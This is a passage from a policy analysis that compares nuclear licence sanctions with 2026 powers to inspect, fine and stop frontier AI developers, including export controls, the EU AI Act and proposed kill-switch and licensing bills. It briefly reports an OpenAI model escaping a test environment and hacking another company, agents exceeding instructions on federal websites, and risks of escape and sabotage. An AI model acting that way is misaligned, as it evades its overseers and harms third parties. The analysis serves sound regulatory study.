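They also went to court. Judges ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the Biblis plant to shut in March 2011, partly because it had not given the owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the August law. But it held that some owners deserved compensation for electricity that earlier legislation had entitled them to produce, and for money they had invested after the government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The government settled in 2021:

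| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON (through its subsidiary PreussenElektra) | €42.5 million |
| Total | About €2.43 billion |

Germany was able to withdraw operating rights from eight reactors at once, but only through its legislature, with strong public support and other power stations available. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Parliament let the last three reactors run until April 2023, three and a half months past their closing date. The consequences of withdrawing operating rights, and a government's willingness to accept them, change with the state of the electricity system.

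Germany compensated companies that had done nothing wrong. An operator that lost its licence through its own violations would have a much weaker claim, so the amount Germany paid is a poor guide to what revocation for bad performance would cost a government.

### Whether an unused threat still works

The third and fourth steps concern what the operator expects. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite dealt with this in *Responsive Regulation*, an influential book of 1992. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) summarises its best-known idea, the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if the milder ones fail. An earlier version by Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, has these layers, from the wide base to the narrow top:

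1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty
4. A criminal prosecution
5. A shutdown or suspended licence
6. Revocation

The reasoning is that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and constant punishment would spoil their goodwill. Some will cheat if it is profitable, so the regulator must be able to get tougher, and must ease off when they reform. The top layer is useful because it makes the lower ones persuasive. Braithwaite also warned that a regulator whose only real power is revocation has little credibility, because everyone can see that it won't take a television station off the air for an ordinary offence.

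On this theory, a regulator that never revokes a licence may be doing very well. Braithwaite's survey of 96 Australian regulators identified a group of "Benign Big Guns", which had enormous powers but almost never used them. But the survey could not measure whether these regulators got better results than the others. A regulator that operators respect and one they have learned to ignore would both have a record of no revocations.

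Shutdowns, the layer just below revocation, are more informative because nuclear regulators do use them. An operator that doubts it will ever lose its licence can still expect a shutdown to cost it $1.2 million a day until the regulator is satisfied. For a power reactor, the open-ended shutdown is in effect the top of the pyramid. The theory would be undermined if operators stayed at a middle layer for years without improving and the regulator never went further. Pilgrim comes closest, having spent three and a half years in Column 4 without being ordered to shut down.

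In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) gave a gloomier account of corporate penalties. He started from the idea that a penalty deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from the offence. A company that can gain $1 million with an 8% chance of being caught would have to face a fine of more than $12.5 million. If the company owns only $10 million, it cannot pay a fine large enough to deter it, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap.

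US nuclear law caps penalties well below what a utility could pay. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 MW reactor breaks the terms of its licence by skipping a separate three-week outage for repairs, and has a 25% chance of being caught.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain from 21 extra days of sales | $25.2 million |
| Fine needed to cancel the gain | $100.8 million |
| Maximum fine for one violation lasting 21 days | $7.8 million |

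A long shutdown can deter this owner, but a fine cannot unless the NRC finds many separate violations. The shutdown at Davis-Besse cost about $600 million, and a 25% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $150 million, six times the gain. But even a penalty that large does little to deter managers who don't believe their reactor is badly damaged, which is presumably why FirstEnergy took the risk.

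Coffee's second difficulty, the overspill problem, is closer to the argument about consequences. Heavy penalties fall on workers, customers and creditors who did nothing wrong, so courts hold back. *Equity fines for corporate crime* quotes a Scottish judge who fined a company over nine deaths and said the fine did not reflect the harm because the company had to be able to stay in business and provide employment. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, adds that a company may threaten to close plants or lay off workers if it has to pay. At a nuclear plant, a very large fine could also use up money meant for maintenance.

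Coffee's remedy is to take the fine in shares. A company worth $20 billion might have to issue new shares to a victims' fund until the fund held 20% of the company. The shareholders would lose about $4 billion, but the company would keep its cash. This might suit a US utility with shareholders, but it would do nothing to a government-owned operator such as EDF, the Tennessee Valley Authority or AECL.

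The overspill problem implies that regulators will be lenient wherever harsh measures hurt bystanders, and a shutdown does hurt them. But a regulator can impose a shutdown more easily than a permanent loss, because the operator can end the shutdown by fixing the plant.

### Too consequential to revoke

People who call a licence too important to withdraw may mean that the regulator cannot revoke it, cannot suspend it, or cannot even look closely at the operator. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

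No regulator has revoked a power reactor's licence for declining performance, which is equally consistent with the claim about revocation and the rival explanation. The rival explanation also accounts for the closed reactors. It is probably the better one for an ordinary power reactor, where a shutdown provides nearly all of the safety that revocation would.

Owners have also spared regulators the decision. In the United States, at least five reactors closed permanently by their owners' choice while the NRC had them under its highest levels of concern:

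| Reactor | Owner's decision | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | August 1997 | On the Watch List, shut since December 1996 |
| Zion Units 1 and 2 | January 1998 | On the Watch List, both shut |
| Millstone Unit 1 | July 1998 | In the worst Watch List category, shut since November 1995 |
| Pilgrim | October 2015 | In Column 4, still running |

The count excludes closures that followed a fault in one large component, such as the two at San Onofre, California, in 2013. It also excludes Fort Calhoun, which had already recovered when its owner closed it.

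All the owners gave money as their main reason for closing. Meeting the NRC's demands was part of the cost, since an owner had to pay for repairs and extra staff before it could count on selling electricity again. For the public, closure has much the same result as revocation, but there is no hearing and the licensee stays in charge of the fuel.

When owners' decisions to close take the place of revocation, however, which plants shut depends on profit. A bad operator whose reactor is productive and cheap to run will pay for repairs and keep it open, while a better operator with an expensive reactor may close. All five closures came when competing electricity was cheap. Since then demand has risen, and owners have prepared closed plants for restart, including Three Mile Island Unit 1. An operator in trouble today has more reason to keep its plant open, so regulators may have to order closures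 that owners would once have chosen themselves.

### Too consequential to suspend

The evidence from power reactors is mostly against the claim that a licence can become too consequential to withdraw. The NRC kept about 2,000 MW shut at Peach Bottom for more than two years, and the Tennessee Valley Authority had all five of its licensed reactors shut down at the same time. The ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is weaker evidence because the reactors there were already idle.

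NRU is the clear exception. It supplied more than half of a world market with a product that decays within days, so it was too important to keep shut for even a month. Davis-Besse is a partial exception, since the owner's costs led to a delay of seven weeks. The deciding factor seems to be how quickly others can replace the plant's output, so a large power station on a well-connected grid may be easier to spare than a small reactor with no competitors.

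### Too consequential to scrutinise

This version would be the most worrying, because a regulator that looks less closely may not discover that it needs to act. It is also the only one with direct statistical evidence. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argued that companies spend money on politics partly to show a regulator that they are willing to fight its decisions. Their mathematical model predicts that large political donors will comply less than small ones, and that the regulator will still monitor them less because it expects any dispute with them to be expensive. They tested this using NRC inspection data for 63 privately operated nuclear plants and their parent companies' political spending, and found strong support for it.

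The study measured political spending and did not test whether the NRC goes easier on a plant because the public needs its electricity. Large donors may also differ from small ones in ways the data don't capture, and the inspections took place under the older system, which gave officials more discretion. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* offers some indirect support, as it found that US electric utilities gave more to state politicians between 1999 and 2010 when they met stronger opposition in regulatory hearings. However, that finding concerns decisions by state regulators, not reactor safety.

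Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a plant's size or type of owner affects how severely a nuclear regulator treats it. The evidence from recent cases is mixed. The NRC's 38% cut in baseline inspection applies to every operating reactor, so it does not favour the important ones. ONR paused planned inspections at Hartlepool partly to help EDF restart the reactors, but it also added an inspector.

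By 2022 Braithwaite had concluded that detecting corporate offences prevents more of them than increasing the penalties does. If that is true of nuclear operators, quietly inspecting a politically powerful company less would do more harm than the regulator's reluctance to revoke its licence. Researchers could repeat Gordon and Hafer's test on inspections since 2000 to find out whether fixed thresholds have removed the advantage of large donors. Adding each plant's share of its regional electricity supply could also show whether plants that are hard to replace have a similar advantage.

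## Powers now available against frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. None needs a licence comparable to a reactor operator's, so a government that sees a developer's safety practice decline has to rely on other powers. The table shows the main ones as of December 2026.

| | US government | European Union | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
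|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Tests models before release if the developer agrees | Can demand documents and test a model | Receives incident reports | Receives incident reports |
| Bind | Voluntary commitments only | Can make a developer's commitments binding | Developer must follow its own published safety framework | Developer must follow its own published safety framework |
| Fine | For breaking export controls, not for poor safety practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
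| Stop | Export controls | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power in its frontier AI law | No power in its frontier AI law |
| Withdraw permission | No licence to withdraw | No licence to withdraw | No licence to withdraw | No licence to withdraw |

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, working with the defence and homeland security departments, to set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine such models early.

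Under the order, officials use a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) adds that the developer and the government choose those partners together.

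This is a narrow inspection of the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order focuses on cybersecurity and continues a shift away from questions such as whether a model shares human values. A developer could pass while cutting its safety staff or ignoring its own test results.

The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have done so. The order cited no statute that would support compulsory permits, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to require them without one.

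### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government used a different law to stop two models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and can apply to foreigners already in the United States. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in any country. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

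Anthropic disputed the reasons but complied. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company took both models offline, so Americans lost access too. It presumably could not check every user's nationality.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. The models had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

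The cost to customers is hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been generally available only since 9 June, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The order covered only the two newest models, and customers could go back to an older one or buy from a competitor. The withdrawal is therefore a weak test of whether a model can become too consequential to stop. An order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be a better test.

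It is also unclear what the government received in return. Anthropic worked with officials while the controls were in force, but there was no public equivalent of the NRC's restart checklist. Other developers could not easily learn from the case what would get their own models withdrawn.

Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. They restrict who can use a technology, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whoever is using it. They also work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a developer loses control once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone with a copy can then run it.

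### GPT-5.6 and the case for calling it licensing

On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. It said the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners, and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

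The government completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

Conner made the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. None of the government's steps amounts to licensing on its own, but together they let it decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Developers are formally free to refuse, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same government carried an implied threat.

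The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticises the president, but others with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued when the order was signed that it would lead to involuntary approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the treatment of GPT-5.6 answered the question of whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

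It answers that question only partly. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". It then sent Anthropic an order but sent OpenAI a request. The government may have had a general policy but applied it more harshly to a company it disliked. Outsiders can't check this because the rules are secret.

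"De facto licensing" describes the practical effect well, though the evidence comes mainly from two releases in one month. The arrangement lacks most of what makes a nuclear licence useful to a regulator. It has no published conditions for inspectors to check, and the government has not committed to monitoring how a developer behaves after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. RANE objects instead that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

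### The September accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

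The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
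| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene a committee of independent board members, who would check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Most of these are easy to fulfil. A company can meet the second by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline. The last commits the company only to "aim" to hold a meeting. The accord's minimum standards are also internal to each company, so a company with weak standards could comply fully.

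A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that describes the accord as nonbinding. The government could criticise the company publicly, or use export controls against its next model if it found a national security reason. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but it would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them.

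The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU has the strongest formal powers now in force. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

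The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can escalate in much the same way as a nuclear regulator:

1. It demands documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can require access to the source code.
3. It can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.
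4. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act describes the measures in the fourth step as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it refuses to hand over documents or give access for testing.

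The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply. The Commission is not known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model in its first four months with these powers.

These powers cover the European market. A developer that withdrew a model there could still sell it in the United States and use it in its own research. Recall also does little for a model whose weights are public, for the reason Khawam gives about export controls.

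### Fines in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks these rules, makes certain false statements about risk or fails to follow its own framework.

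The duty to follow the framework gives the state some power over a developer in decline. If a company has promised to test each model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change with a justification, so a developer that lowered its standards openly might not break any rule.

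New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The legislature originally passed a much stronger version, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The governor negotiated a law based on disclosure instead.

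The next table compares the maximum fines for an invented developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $5.7 million an hour.

| | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | About 11 minutes |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

A state could multiply its fine by proving several violations, but would need to prove hundreds to match the European maximum. The publicity may matter more to a frontier AI developer than the money. Neither state's law provides for ordering a developer to stop training or selling a model.

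### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills would give the US government a clear power to stop a model. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted for introduction in July 2026. It would also require large developers to have a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in them. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

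These verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. If they found that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, they would have to report it to the government and the developer simultaneously, as the independent monitors at Millstone did. The department could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but not a developer's, because the bill does not license developers.

The stopping power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and the developer's internal use of the model as well as its release. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order served on 1 March would proceed like this:

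| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect, usually after the developer has had notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 10 April | Latest date for a decision if the developer asked on the last day |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| Mid-July | A final order issued in mid-April lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

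The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing. Courts could generally review only a final order, which would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. The order would also bind modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by making small changes and renaming the model.

The licensee of a shut reactor bears the burden of proof, whereas under this bill the government would have to prove its case again every 90 days. That requirement protects developers from an official who wants to punish them, but also gives developers a reason to wait for the order to expire.

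It is unclear how high the bar would be. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that any such risk is present once the model exists, but a developer would say "imminent" must mean more than that.

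On either reading, the finding has to concern a model. Suppose a developer's safety team has lost half its staff and tests are running months late, but nobody has found a dangerous ability in its latest model. The government could order an extra assessment, seek fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the bill and ask a court to enforce the bill's requirements, but it could not easily use the emergency power. The NRC, by contrast, could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant over its operators' conduct alone.

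Under the bill, anyone who defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The hypothetical developer earns that in under two hours, so the fine might not deter it. The bill also provides for court injunctions and up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an order. Executives would find those harder to treat as a business expense.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of June's events, but only if the government cited that risk as a substantial part of its reason. An order based on another national security concern might fall outside the clause. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office,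 names the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as the kind of state law this provision targets.

### Other bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep a working means of slowing or shutting down their most powerful models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, starting with a slowdown and going as far as a full shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) cites the "awkward" use of export law in June as one reason for the bill.

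The technical requirement fills a gap, since an order to stop is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. According to the article, the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which could be too late for a model that is dangerous before release. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but wants further action on the risk of human extinction.

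The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to requiring permission. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing is weaker than a licence unless the government can block the release of a model that does badly.

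None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. If a model might do harm within days, a power that requires going to court first could be useless.

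Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They could point out that it would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said it would rewrite it. A court's approval would at least guard against the arbitrary treatment that critics saw in June, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection.

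In November Amodei proposed a broader set of powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

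The plan would let the government act earlier than the October draft would, while a model is still in training and has no customers to lose. The waiting period would also apply without proof that a particular model was dangerous. But somebody would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and developers would have an incentive to argue that theirs was not.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and its challengers cannot. Anthropic could pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor could. But a waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, and Congress could exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending thresholds. The objection is a good reason to examine who would have to comply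 and who would choose the evaluators, but it does not show that the government can do without a power to stop a dangerous model.

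## Designing sanctions for a frontier AI developer's licence

A government that wants to act when an AI company becomes careless, and not only when one of its models proves dangerous, needs power over the company itself. A licence could provide that power, but its drafter should copy only some of the sanctions used against nuclear operators.

### From licensing models to licensing companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI work and be able to revoke licences. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier developers. It also considered requiring a licence to release or even develop the most capable models, and acknowledged the risks of premature rules and of capture by industry.

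Many early proposals chose which models to cover by the amount of computing power used to train them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold.

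One proposal would regulate companies rather than individual models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Ball argued earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that companies change more slowly than models. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a training method, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish its own safety committee.

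A developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier are harder to deal with, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They also leave open how strict the rules should be, with options ranging from simple disclosure to nuclear-style licences with constant inspection.

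*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) has a more detailed plan for sanctions. FINRA is a private body, supervised by a federal agency, that US securities brokers must join and fund. In an AI version, examiners would audit everything from how developers choose training data to how they monitor released models. Models for internal use would have to pass safety tests too. The industry body would impose milder sanctions, such as closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and the government would handle large fines and suspensions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed versions of the idea in July 2026.

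Developers disagree about the power to block a model's release. OpenAI's June proposal would not give the evaluator that power, whereas Anthropic's would give it to the government, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models.

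Amodei's November plan would also let an agency stop a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even without an imminent risk. In *AI*, a commentary on the plan, Parekh (2026) calls this close to a licence to train. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and a colleague called for limits on AI's capability relative to people, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

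### The case against a licence

A licence could protect established developers from new competitors, which was Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a threshold based on computing power would too. But a company whose research budget grew from $900 million to $1.1 billion would cross the spending threshold and face every duty at once, so the drafter should phase them in. Thomas would not let the industry body set the threshold, since its members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

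Capture is harder to prevent, because the regulator would need engineers who can earn about $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, so that it can advise officials and companies. At $1 million each, 84 engineers would use up that entire sum. An understaffed regulator would have to rely on the developers' own experts, much as NRC staff relied on FirstEnergy's account of its inspections.

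Licensing could also slow useful work, or help a rival country catch up. In September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China. The government also may not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says that acting early may entrench bad policy, while acting late may leave society exposed. It favours California's approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims.

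But according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. These objections are therefore a better argument for a narrow licence than for no licence. A narrow licence could cover a handful of companies, leave a careful one largely alone, and become stricter only when safety practice gets worse.

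Such a licence would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme like those for aircraft, drugs and reactors would survive one, because its procedure would give developers enough legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects AI models. Those safeguards would be a weaker defence for revoking a company's whole licence than for delaying one model.

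### How far the nuclear comparison holds

If a developer lost its licence, someone who uses its model to draft emails could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, but a bank that had spent six months testing the model on loan applications would have to repeat much of that work. Competitors may also lack room for new customers. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service because it was short of computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If a rival of similar size had closed that week, OpenAI would have struggled to absorb its users. France had a similar problem in 2022, when too many reactors stopped at the same time.

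After a nuclear plant closes, its fuel still gives off decay heat that must be removed. A closed AI developer would leave behind model weights, which are files it could delete within hours. But deletion would destroy evidence that investigators might need, and the hazard would remain if anyone had stolen even one copy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders.

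Keeping a developer's systems secure is a lot of work, even for a rich company. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that had lost its licence and was losing engineers would find this work harder. Some of those engineers would also take valuable training methods to their next employer. A closed developer therefore needs someone competent to look after it, as a closed reactor does, though probably not for as long.

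The NRC can express a broken pump as an increase in core damage frequency, but AI has no common scale for measuring decline. Researchers disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive and how much of it should cause alarm. Fault counts are hard to interpret, since Anthropic's 18,000 repairs could reflect past neglect, present diligence, or both. Anyone drafting sanctions would have to start with facts about conduct, such as whether a company finished its safety tests before it used a model.

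ONR usually reviews a reactor's safety case every ten years, and the NRC needs two years of findings to declare a cross-cutting issue. An AI regulator that waited two years would be judging models that the company no longer used. OpenAI gave its first partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, eleven weeks later. At that pace, it would make about nine such releases in two years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

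A large AI developer may be harder to spare than a single reactor on a large grid, though easier than NRU, whose isotopes had few other sources. The United States has 94 power reactors but, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 count, only five to ten frontier developers. A fault in one widely used model, or its sudden withdrawal, could disrupt businesses in many industries at once. Financial markets are also exposed, since Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press.

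### What a regulator could stop

An order to stop a developer could apply to any of four activities, with very different costs.

| Activity | Who bears most of the cost | Danger that stopping it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | The developer and its investors | Accidents during training, and a more dangerous next model | Models that already exist |
| Internal use of the newest model | The developer's engineers | Escape, sabotage, and AI that speeds up its own development | Theft of the weights |
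| A new release | The developer, and customers waiting for it | Misuse by the public | Accidents inside the company |
| An existing service | Customers | Harm now under way | Accidents inside the company |

Recent voluntary pauses suggest that developers can tolerate stopping training for weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the pause also covered internal use of its most advanced models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

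Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a pause costs, and Anthropic chose when to pause. An unexpected order to pause in the middle of a run would cost more, but it need not ruin the run, because training runs often fail partway and engineers restart them from a saved copy. The developer could also use some of the idle chips to serve customers, who were short of capacity in September.

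Internal use is harder to stop completely. Scientific American reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A total ban would delay the security repairs that the regulator wants. A narrower order could bar only the use of the newest model for research to make future models more capable.

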